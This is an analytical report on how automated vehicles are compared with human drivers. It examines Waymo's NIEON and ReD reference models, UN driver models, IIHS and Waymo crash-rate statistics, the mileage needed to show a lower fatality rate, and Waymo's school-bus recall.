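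Scanlon and colleagues describe how Waymo calculates the model driver's response time. For each kind of conflict, Waymo writes down the driver's initial hypothesis and the surprising alternative. An analyst following set rules marks when the evidence for the alternative begins and when it ends, and the time between the two is the ramp-up time. A statistical model that Waymo fitted to recordings of real drivers converts the ramp-up time into a response time.

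NIEON then brakes and may also swerve. Its deceleration rises over about 0.28 seconds to 8.3 metres per second squared, compared with 7 in the stopping-distance examples. Waymo took these values from what people did in recorded crashes and near-crashes.

Waymo defines an "always attentive" driver as one who is looking through the windscreen at the road ahead and is neither sleepy nor intoxicated, though she may still be thinking about work. NIEON also uses a single response time for each situation, although attentive people differ. A vehicle that beats NIEON has therefore beaten one estimate of an attentive person's response, which is not the fastest response a person could manage.

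### Sixteen conflicts in Chandler

Waymo tested its system against NIEON on fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix where its driverless taxis were operating. Chandler had 107 such crashes from 2008 to 2017, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them without knowing who would use the results or why. Waymo then replaced one of the drivers in each crash with a simulation of its own vehicle. It excluded roles that its minivan could not fill, such as a heavy lorry, and roads that had speed limits above 45 mph or had changed since the crash. That left 91 roles in 72 crashes.

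In 52 of these roles, the original driver had made the initial mistake, for example by running a red light. The simulated vehicle avoided all 52 crashes without an urgent manoeuvre, mainly because it did not repeat that mistake. In the other 39, it had to respond to somebody else's mistake. Three of those were collisions from behind that it could not have prevented. It avoided another 20 by driving cautiously enough that it never had to brake or swerve hard. The remaining 16 turned into conflicts, and Waymo compared its vehicle with NIEON only in these.

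| Type of conflict | Number | Waymo's vehicle prevented | NIEON prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, cyclist or head-on | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Junction | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | | 93% | 84% |

The last row gives the estimated risk of serious injury, summed over the 16 conflicts, as a percentage of the total for the original crashes. The figure was 7% for Waymo's vehicle and 16% for NIEON.

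All six collisions that NIEON failed to prevent involved someone turning left across its path. Waymo's vehicle avoided two of them and had less dangerous collisions in the other four, which Scanlon and colleagues attribute mainly to its earlier response. Response time should matter most in conflicts of this kind, and in three of the six NIEON had not begun to act by the time of impact.

The sample is very small. The two drivers had different outcomes in only two conflicts. Both differences favoured Waymo's vehicle, but if either driver were equally likely to do better, that would happen one time in four. The injury figures are stronger evidence because all six differences favoured Waymo's vehicle, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. Even so, 16 conflicts on the slower roads of one sunny suburb cannot represent American driving.

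All four researchers worked for Waymo, which also wrote the vehicle's software, the simulator and NIEON. Some of their choices counted against the company, such as giving every software module its 95th-percentile delay at the same time, which would rarely happen on the road. Others favored it, such as not simulating component failures or the very longest delays. Such delays can be long, as PerceptIn's slowest cycle took more than four times the average. The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, so a swerving vehicle had little to hit. The paper does not include a full technical description of NIEON.

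Human drivers caused every crash in the set, so it contains no examples of mistakes that only machines make. The 52 avoided crashes show that the vehicle does not repeat those drivers' errors. A system like Uber's, which repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, might have avoided many of the same crashes.

### The speed that NIEON inherits

Because NIEON starts each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's vehicle has reached, the vehicle's own approach affects the result.

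The simulated human driver, NIEON, inherited the Waymo vehicle's approach, which sometimes made it look better. NIEON reduced the injury risk in five of its six collisions, but in three of the six it never acted before impact. In at least two cases, then, the improvement over the original crash came entirely from the Waymo vehicle's approach, and an attentive person who was speeding would have done worse. In one left-turn crash, the inherited approach made NIEON look worse. The original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit and Waymo's vehicle was travelling at it, so NIEON hit slightly harder than the real driver had.

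More seriously, the comparison cannot detect a vehicle that drives too fast for the circumstances. Suppose it passes a school at 25 mph where a careful person would do 15. NIEON also starts at 25, and the vehicle does better because it brakes sooner. If both had started at 15, both might have stopped in time, and the vehicle would have shown no advantage. The vehicle can prevent a collision that NIEON would not only if both start fast enough for NIEON to crash.

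This supports Koopman's objection that such contests begin too late. In the Chandler results, the vehicle could have avoided 36 crashes as the responding driver. It prevented 20 of them by driving cautiously, before any contest began, and 12 by braking or swerving hard, only two more than NIEON would have prevented. Nobody knows how many of the 20 an attentive person would also have avoided, because NIEON has no driving style. Scanlon and colleagues suggested a second reference model to answer that question.

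### How ReD works

Waymo's successor to NIEON, which it built with Delft University of Technology, is ReD, short for Reference Driver. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would respond, whereas ReD simulates the whole process of noticing, judging and acting. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, set out the steps. The model repeats them many times during a conflict:

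1. The simulated driver looks at the other vehicle. She does not receive its distance and speed directly, only how large it looks and how fast it is growing. A car of width *w* at distance *d*, closing at speed *u*, fills an angle of about *w*/*d*, which grows at a rate of about *wu*/*d*². For a car 1.8 metres wide closing at 5 metres per second, that is 1.3 degrees a second at 20 metres but only 0.14 at 60 metres. Below a certain rate, she does not notice the growth at all.
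2. She updates her belief about what the other vehicle is doing. The model stores this belief as a set of possible positions and speeds. By Bayes' rule, the new belief in each possibility is proportional to the old belief, carried forward in time, multiplied by how well that possibility fits what she now sees.
3. She predicts what will happen next. The model runs each possibility forward with some random variation, and at first it favours futures in which the other driver obeys the rules. When the other driver breaks one, the model relaxes that assumption.
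4. She checks her present plan against those futures. A plan scores badly if it leads to a collision, takes her out of her lane, needs harsh braking or costs her speed. The model treats a bad score as surprise and adds it up from one step to the next. She keeps to her plan until the total reaches a threshold.
5. She chooses a new manoeuvre. The model generates a limited number of plans that combine braking, steering and accelerating, and selects the one with the best expected result. Moving her foot from the accelerator to the brake takes 0.2 seconds.

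Because the cycle then starts again, she can change her mind halfway through a swerve, which NIEON cannot do.

In one simulated run, two cars travel at 34 mph with a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the front car brakes hard. The driver behind takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to move her foot, for a total of 1.4 seconds. At very short gaps, her response time levels off at about one second.

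The approach comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory that living things act to minimise surprise. Under this theory, drivers also have a reason to gather information, for example by edging out to see round an obstacle. The information-seeking part of the model made little difference in the tests, and Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without it ReD would resemble a standard engineering method for planning under uncertainty. The model's theoretical origin matters less than how closely it matches human behaviour.

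### How well ReD matches people

The researchers tuned ReD by hand on two situations. In the first, a car in front brakes suddenly. Over 896 runs, the model's response times rose with the gap between the cars, much as they do in a pooled analysis of earlier experiments. The model also braked harder in more urgent situations, as people do.

The second was a driving-simulator experiment in Leeds in which an oncoming car swerved towards the participant's lane. When the car came in at an intermediate angle, most of the 21 or 22 people who faced it crashed, apparently because they could not tell which way it would go, and ReD crashed in 82% of its runs. When the angle was steep or shallow, ReD usually avoided a crash, as people did, but at the shallow angle it typically began to steer at least half a second later than they did.

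The third situation was the best test of ReD because it had not been used for tuning. In a Canadian simulator study, a car turned right at a red light without giving way. Half of the participants first encountered a car that had been waiting at the line, and half encountered one that never slowed down. Like the 26 people in each group, ReD avoided most collisions in the first version and often crashed in the second. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs. This is good evidence that the model works beyond the situations used to tune it, though each of the three situations involved only one other vehicle, and two came from simulators, where drivers are in no danger.

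The limits that make the ReD benchmark crash so often are deliberate. When the researchers let ReD consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate for the intermediate swerve fell from 82% to 52%. When they removed the accumulation of surprise, so that the simulated driver reacted as soon as it detected a change, it avoided every collision with the car that never slowed down. These results support the industry's case, because an automated vehicle doesn't have to move a foot to the brake and can compare far more plans than a person can.

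Without the evidence accumulation step, however, the modeled driver mostly crashed in the shallow version of the swerve, which it had usually survived with that step. It braked at once because the right direction to steer was not yet clear, and it stopped where the oncoming car could hit it. By the time the oncoming car's path was clear, the stopped car could not move aside. A faster response is therefore not always safer than waiting for more evidence.

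The published tests show little of the anticipation that Waymo claims for ReD, because each starts with another vehicle already creating the danger. ReD's perception of movement also works only for objects straight ahead. Schumann and colleagues say further work is needed on pedestrians stepping into the road, bad weather, darkness and road users hidden behind obstacles. Waymo describes the model as fully automated and free of hand-written rules, but for these tests the researchers set the relevant traffic norms separately for each situation.

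Four of the seven researchers work for Waymo. But unlike the Chandler study, this one comes with code that outside researchers may use for non-commercial work, so they can test ReD on situations Waymo did not choose. Waymo's announcement did not include any results comparing its own vehicle with the new model.

### The UN's competent and careful driver

Regulators must also choose a human standard, and their choice determines which vehicles may be sold. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No. 157* covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway. Such a system must avoid any collision that a "competent and careful human driver" could have prevented, and the regulation includes two computer models of that driver as guidance. The system should also prevent some crashes that a person could not.

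In the first model, when a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of about 7.6 metres per second squared. The driver brakes only if the cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding.

The model driver's delay is 1.15 seconds whether the other car moves sideways slowly or quickly. If a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it is about 0.1 metres over the line when she begins to brake. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over, and most of the car is in her lane. NIEON's variable delay is meant to address this problem.

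The second model came from researchers at the European Commission. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) criticises models that either do nothing or brake fully, because a defensive driver slows gently before an emergency arises. Its alternative predicts where both cars are heading and brakes in proportion to the risk. The researchers found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of crashes that counted as unpreventable, so this model sets a higher standard for automated vehicles.

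Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both models against real drivers. They took 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in sharply, all from the large American naturalistic study. They replaced the driver's braking with a steady speed and gave control to each model in turn. If nobody had reacted, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

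| | First UN model | Second UN model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The first model crashed three times in situations where ordinary drivers had avoided a crash, each time when the other car was moving sideways quickly. Olleja and colleagues conclude that it does not represent a competent and careful driver, and that a vehicle could pass a test against it and still be dangerous. They consider the second model too cautious. It braked more than 2 seconds before the real driver in five cases, and once for a car still two lanes away.

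The comparison is slightly unfair to the first model. The researchers used only near-crashes, so every real driver in the sample had avoided a crash. They also excluded drivers who were distracted or who steered instead of braking. A model of a typical competent driver might reasonably crash now and then where these 38 drivers did not. The researchers recommend testing such models on crashes as well. The model's delay is still a flaw, though, because it does not change with urgency.

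The two models' medians differ by 1.2 seconds, the same as the gap between the slow and quick responders in the stopping-distance table. The choice of human model can therefore matter as much as a machine's entire advantage in reaction time.

The choice of driver model will soon affect many more vehicles. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that UN members adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on June 24, to take effect in January 2027. According to UN News (2026), a system must match or exceed a competent human driver, but the rules do not specify one model of that driver. Proposed wording in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the driver as a general concept, leaves each manufacturer to explain how it applies that concept, and ranks no approach above the others. A company could therefore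 pick a lenient model, and a regulator would notice only if they understood how the models differ.

### What the model can say about Santa Monica

Waymo's vehicle struck the girl in Santa Monica in January 2026 at under 6 mph, and the company calculated that an attentive driver would have hit her at 14 mph. Waymo says that she came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV and that the 14 mph figure came from its "peer-reviewed model", which it did not name. The model is more likely to be NIEON than ReD, whose publication Waymo announced only in June. If so, the simulated driver was also going 17 mph when the girl appeared, because NIEON uses the vehicle's own speed.

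The published speeds put the vehicle's lead in braking at roughly 0.3 seconds. They also allow a rough estimate of how much a slower approach would have helped, though neither Waymo nor the investigators made it. The estimate assumes that both drivers brake at a steady 8 metres per second squared, close to NIEON's maximum, which makes the lead about 0.26 seconds. It also assumes that the brakes reach full force at once and that the girl appears at the same distance whatever the approach speed. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 3.2 metres, so when she appeared she was 3.2 metres away plus the distance the vehicle covered before it braked.

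The highest speed from which the attentive driver could have stopped in time depends on her response time, which Waymo has not published.

| Attentive driver's response time | Vehicle's response time | Distance to the girl when she appeared | Highest speed at which the attentive driver stops in time | Highest speed at which the vehicle stops in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 s | 0 s | 3.2 m | about 12 mph | about 16 mph |
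| 1.0 s | 0.74 s | 8.8 m | about 14 mph | about 16 mph |
| 1.5 s | 1.24 s | 12.6 m | just under 15 mph | about 16 mph |

The top row is a limiting case, because no vehicle responds instantly and no driver recognises a child and brakes in a quarter of a second. If ReD's minimum of about one second is a fair guide, the middle row is more realistic. In that row, an attentive driver travelling at 14 mph instead of 17 would not have hit the girl, whereas one who responded 0.26 seconds sooner at 17 mph, matching the machine's response time, would still have hit her at 6 mph.

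The vehicle had slowed to 6 mph and needed less than half a metre more to stop. If it had been travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the school zone that had ended about 40 feet earlier, it would have stopped short of her in every row. An attentive driver at 15 mph who took one second to respond would still have hit her, at about 8 mph. These margins are thin, and small errors in Waymo's rounded speeds could shift them by a mile an hour or so. The girl might also have been somewhere else by the time a slower car arrived.

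The estimate supports both sides of the dispute. At the same approach speed, the automated vehicle does clearly better than an attentive human, who would probably have injured the child more severely. But a person who had slowed to 14 mph because children were about would have done better than the automated vehicle, despite much slower reflexes.

NHTSA's investigation concerns whether the vehicle was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. NIEON cannot be used to judge this, because its modeled driver would also have approached at 17 mph. ReD could in principle choose its own speed, but the published version does not yet handle pedestrians who cross from behind a parked vehicle. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

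## What the crash records show

A simulated contest starts once a vehicle is already in trouble, whereas crash records also reflect how often it gets into trouble. For one company, Waymo, these records now cover enough driving to compare its vehicles with human drivers in the same cities. In the main independent comparison, *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted police-reportable crashes, those serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes that injured someone.

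Waymo supplied the mileage and the written accounts of its crashes. The researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count, and that decision has a large effect on the result.

### How 1,692 reports became 64 crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until it raised the threshold in June 2025, they had to report almost any contact, and one reported that a vehicle had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers report far less, and according to IIHS, around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Comparing raw counts would therefore make a company look worse for obeying the reporting rules.

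Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records. Many were duplicates, partly because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise each filed a report on every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a vehicle. They also dropped two accounts that were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

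The researchers read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the vehicle had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They counted every crash in which an airbag deployed, but usually left out those in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. They accepted 159 crashes, of which 89 involved Waymo vehicles. In 64 of those 89, no human driver was aboard.

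This last judgement matters most because it determines whether Waymo's crash rate is above or below the human rate of 4.06 per million miles. Without it, the researchers would have counted all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes on public roads over the 50 million miles, a rate of 7.4 per million miles and nearly twice the human rate. Counting only the 64 crashes that remained after they applied it gives a rate of 1.28.

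At the human rate for each city, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes, but the researchers counted 64. To reach 192, they would need to have wrongly rejected 128 of the 308 crashes they left out. They checked the crashes they had judged unreportable, across all companies, and found signs of police involvement in 16%. Adding back 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes would still leave its total about 40% below the human figure. The researchers also counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Of the 64 crashes, 39 were "maybes", and without them the reduction would be 87%.

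The companies' written accounts are weaker evidence. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to sort the same kind of federal reports and found that many accounts omitted facts recorded elsewhere in the form. The model labelled 18% of crashes in which an airbag deployed as unreportable because the company's account never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by using the form's airbag entry, but they depended on what the companies chose to write about the extent of the damage.

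### The four cities

| | Driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

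Waymo had two crashes in Austin, and people driving the same distance would have had 1.9. Two crashes are too few to show whether Waymo does better or worse than people there. The data are consistent with a true crash rate for Waymo anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

San Francisco's smaller reduction probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city. The Phoenix figure may overstate the advantage. Arizona requires police reports for damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which adds minor human crashes to the comparison.

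### Waymo's own figures

The IIHS study now covers less than a fifth of Waymo's total miles. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in those four areas and Austin's neighbor in the data, Atlanta. By its count, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. In Austin, where it has now driven 21 million miles, it reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

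For its human benchmark, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It can't adjust for time of day because the public mileage data are yearly averages.

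These choices produce a much higher human rate than the IIHS method does.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's vehicles | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The Waymo and IIHS percentages agree, but the rates behind them differ by a factor of about two and a half. Waymo tries to count every alleged injury, for both its own vehicles and human drivers, while IIHS counts only the injuries people would report. The two human rates differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 and the IIHS rate is 1.27. The comparison least favourable to Waymo uses its own higher count for its vehicles and the lower IIHS count for human drivers, and Waymo's rate is still about 55% lower.

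Some of the reduction in injuries is due to empty vehicles rather than better driving. Of the 64 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of crashes involving vehicles with passengers. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a fairly serious crash injures somebody. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is aboard. The rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle was also 82% lower, which suggests that empty vehicles explain only a small part of the result.

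### Which crashes became rarer

The IIHS data fit fairly well with the industry's view that attention and quick responses should do the most to reduce crashes in which a driver hits the car ahead or runs off the road with no other vehicle involved.

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Difference from people, per mile | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
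| Hit from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Only one vehicle in the crash | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
| Side impact, mostly at junctions | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| Hit a cyclist, or a cyclist hit it | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 3.7 times as high |

The first two rows cover collisions between two vehicles. The cyclist row is based on three crashes. In Waymo's larger record, injury crashes with cyclists are 86% less frequent.

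The two rear-end rows can also be compared without mileage data. Every rear-end crash between two cars has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so among human drivers the ratio of striking to struck cars is one to one. Waymo's vehicles struck twice and were struck 13 times, a ratio of about 0.15. Jang calculated the same ratio for all companies' driverless vehicles, using crashes that were serious by objective signs, and got 0.12, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.23.

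This is stronger evidence than a crash rate in one respect. A driver who keeps to quiet streets will strike and be struck less often, so the choice of streets largely cancels out of the ratio. Jang also sensibly used the form's record of which parts of the vehicles touched to determine which vehicle struck the other. The language model had recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which that record showed the automated vehicle hitting something, because the companies' wording had led it towards the opposite conclusion. Teoh and colleagues relied on the written accounts for this point, so it matters that Jang's ratio agrees with theirs.

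A vehicle that often braked for no reason would also have a low ratio, because other drivers would keep hitting it from behind. But Waymo's vehicles were hit from behind no more often than human drivers, and probably less often. Rear-end crashes still make up nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's own record, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169. An automated vehicle's attention does little to protect it when the driver behind isn't paying attention.

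The largest reduction is in crashes at junctions. Waymo estimates that average drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions over its 271 million miles, and its vehicles had 15. Suppose that in each of these crashes one driver broke a rule and the other did not. A machine that never broke a rule but otherwise drove like a person would avoid the half it would have caused, and would still have about 200. Waymo's vehicles therefore also seem to avoid most of the crashes that other drivers would cause. Seeing a speeding car early and braking at once would help them do this, and so would entering junctions slowly or choosing routes with easier junctions.

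Jang found a related pattern in crashes between vehicles on crossing roads, where the automated vehicle was already stationary in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. These figures are hard to interpret because a vehicle that detects trouble early and stops before the impact would produce them, but so would a hesitant vehicle that stops where nobody expects it to.

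### What a crash rate cannot separate

Waymo's vehicles crash at about a third of the human rate. They may enter a third as many conflicts and handle them like an ordinary driver, or enter just as many and avoid crashing in far more of them. In the Chandler simulations, caution prevented 20 of the crashes that other drivers had started, and hard braking or swerving prevented 12, so the explanation may be a mixture of the two.

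A cautious following distance can be mistaken for skill. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision as long as its response time is shorter than the gap between them in seconds. A person who glances away for 1.5 seconds as the car ahead brakes, and then takes another 1.5 seconds to respond, needs a gap of three seconds. She would hit the car ahead at 2.7 seconds, the typical human gap in the recordings that Hu and colleagues studied, but not at 3.5 seconds, the typical gap for Waymo's vehicles. A longer gap could therefore account for much of the 91% reduction even if Waymo's vehicles had no advantage in attention or reflexes.

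Detailed maps and obedience to speed limits should also lower the crash rate, and neither depends on fast responses or all-round vision.

The choice of roads matters too. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's vehicles travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Nearly half of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although the human records often lacked a speed limit. Slow streets have fewer crashes in which a lone car leaves the road at speed, so part of the 85% reduction in single-vehicle crashes may reflect where Waymo drove. Researchers can't correct for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit for Waymo or human drivers.

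Both the IIHS benchmark and Waymo's own describe the average driver, including lapses in attention and sobriety. Waymo wrote that it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If attention and sobriety would remove a third of crashes, as IIHS researchers estimated in 2020, such drivers would have roughly 2.7 police-reportable crashes per million miles, twice Waymo's 1.28. Lapses would have to account for two-thirds of all human crashes for attentive, sober drivers to match Waymo's rate.

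### Cummings's comparison and Waymo's reply

Cummings, by contrast, found in one paper that robotaxis were four to eight times as likely to crash as human-driven cars, according to the transport website London Reconnections. The trucking magazine Land Line reports that she examined Cruise, Waymo and Zoox in California and traced a relatively high number of crashes to "phantom braking" (braking for no real hazard) and to difficulty with the way people drive. She put the human rate at 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles on non-interstate roads, and the rate for ride-hail drivers, such as Uber and Lyft drivers, at nearly 1,400.

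On its safety page, Waymo raises two objections that apply to comparisons of this kind, though it doesn't name Cummings. The first is that companies report any contact, which human drivers don't do. The second is that a company's record counts its own vehicles' crashes over their own miles, so the fair human figure is the number of crashed vehicles per mile, which is about 1.8 times the number of crashes per mile. For example, if two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100.

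Cummings's human rate of 224 per 100 million miles appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Multiplying it by 1.8 to count vehicles gives 403, almost the same as the 406 crash involvements per 100 million miles that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers. The IIHS data can also come close to her result. Waymo's unfiltered rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles is 3.3 times her human rate of 2.24, not far below the bottom of her range. Counting crashed vehicles on the human side reduces the multiple to 1.8, and also removing the crashes that nobody would have reported turns it into a 68% reduction. The two studies therefore differ mainly in how they count, and the IIHS method is better on both points.

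Her ride-hail figure deserves more attention. Ride-hail drivers work the same busy streets as robotaxis, and their companies probably hear about minor bumps that are never reported to police. That makes Waymo's unfiltered rate a more reasonable match for theirs, and at 7.4 crashes per million miles it was about half their 14. Waymo says no public data on these drivers are good enough for a proper comparison.

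A fleet that often braked for phantom obstacles should be hit from behind more often than human drivers are, and Waymo's vehicles are not. This doesn't rule out frequent phantom braking by the other companies' vehicles in her study.

### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

Cruise's vehicles, like Waymo's, could not get drunk, tired or bored. Yet in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a comparison of fleets in San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was below that of human drivers and Cruise's was well above it. Supervised test vehicles crashed about as often as Uber drivers.

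Even so, the driverless vehicles of companies other than Waymo, most of them Cruise's, seem to have been good at not hitting the car ahead. Jang's ratio for them is 0.14, although the sample is small and the true ratio could be as high as 0.45. Cruise's trouble was with T-bone crashes, in which the front of one vehicle hits the side of another at roughly a right angle. These made up 29% of its police-reportable driverless crashes, against 17% of Waymo's. So a vehicle can evidently be better than people at one narrow task and still be a worse driver overall.

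The crash that led General Motors to close Cruise in December 2024 also had little to do with reflexes. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise taxi. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) describes how the taxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with her pinned underneath, whereas a human driver would probably have stayed put.

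There is little evidence about other operators. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. Zoox had 10 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, but without its mileage nobody can tell whether that is many or few. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for Tesla's driverless taxis for the same reason. Tesla does publish mileage for FSD (Supervised), but a person watches the road in those cars, so the crash rate would describe the car and driver together.

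### Deaths and the 275 million miles

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more driving to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how much, starting from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a fleet's true rate is *F* deaths per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *F*, the fleet must drive far enough that a rate of *F* would leave only a 5% chance of no deaths:

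*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*)

With *F* at 0.0000000109, *n* is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock considered this a barrier because 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, within 2% of the target, and at its present pace will pass 275 million early in July.

However, the calculation requires that there be no deaths, regardless of blame. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. It reports about three crashes with a serious injury or death through June, so at most about three were fatal, not counting any for which it couldn't obtain a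 police report.

Each fatal crash raises the mileage required. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a fleet on city streets, and it counts deaths, while the fleet's record counts each vehicle in a fatal crash. Teoh and colleagues provide a better benchmark. Human drivers in the four cities they studied were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

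| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Against the city benchmark, 271 million miles would be enough to show a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers' if Waymo had one fatal crash, but not quite enough if it had two. Waymo had none in the IIHS study period, but this is weak evidence that it is safer. At the human rate, it would have had only 1.1 fatal crashes on average in 50 million miles, and a fleet no safer than people would have had none about one time in three.

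Showing that a fleet is safer by a given margin takes longer still. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that pace it would need more than 50 years. A larger true difference would take fewer miles to detect. But the software keeps changing, so by the time a fleet has driven enough miles, most of them will have been driven by versions no longer on the road.

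## Unfamiliar situations on public roads

Crash records leave out mistakes that don't lead to a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone or driving through a closed freeway lane. Waymo's driverless taxis made both mistakes repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. In many of these cases the vehicle had detected what mattered and had plenty of time to act, so faster reactions or a wider field of view would not have helped. The software misjudged the situation, much as Uber's did in Tempe when it tracked Elaine Herzberg for five seconds without recognizing that she was crossing the road.

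### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. Drivers must stop and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and pulls in the arm, because a child may cross in front of the bus, where drivers cannot see her.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo vehicle with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the vehicle stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened already.

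Waymo vehicles had illegally passed stopped school buses, mostly in Austin. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo on behalf of NHTSA, Topka (2025) wrote that the city's school district had documented 19 cases. The district wanted the vehicles off the road when children were travelling to and from school, and Topka asked whether Waymo would comply.

Waymo explained the cause in a defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its vehicles were supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on, but also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a vehicle sometimes stopped for a bus, calculated that it might be blocking the bus, and drove on to get out of its way.

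Both aims are sensible, but a human driver knows that a bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave, so nobody can be delaying it.
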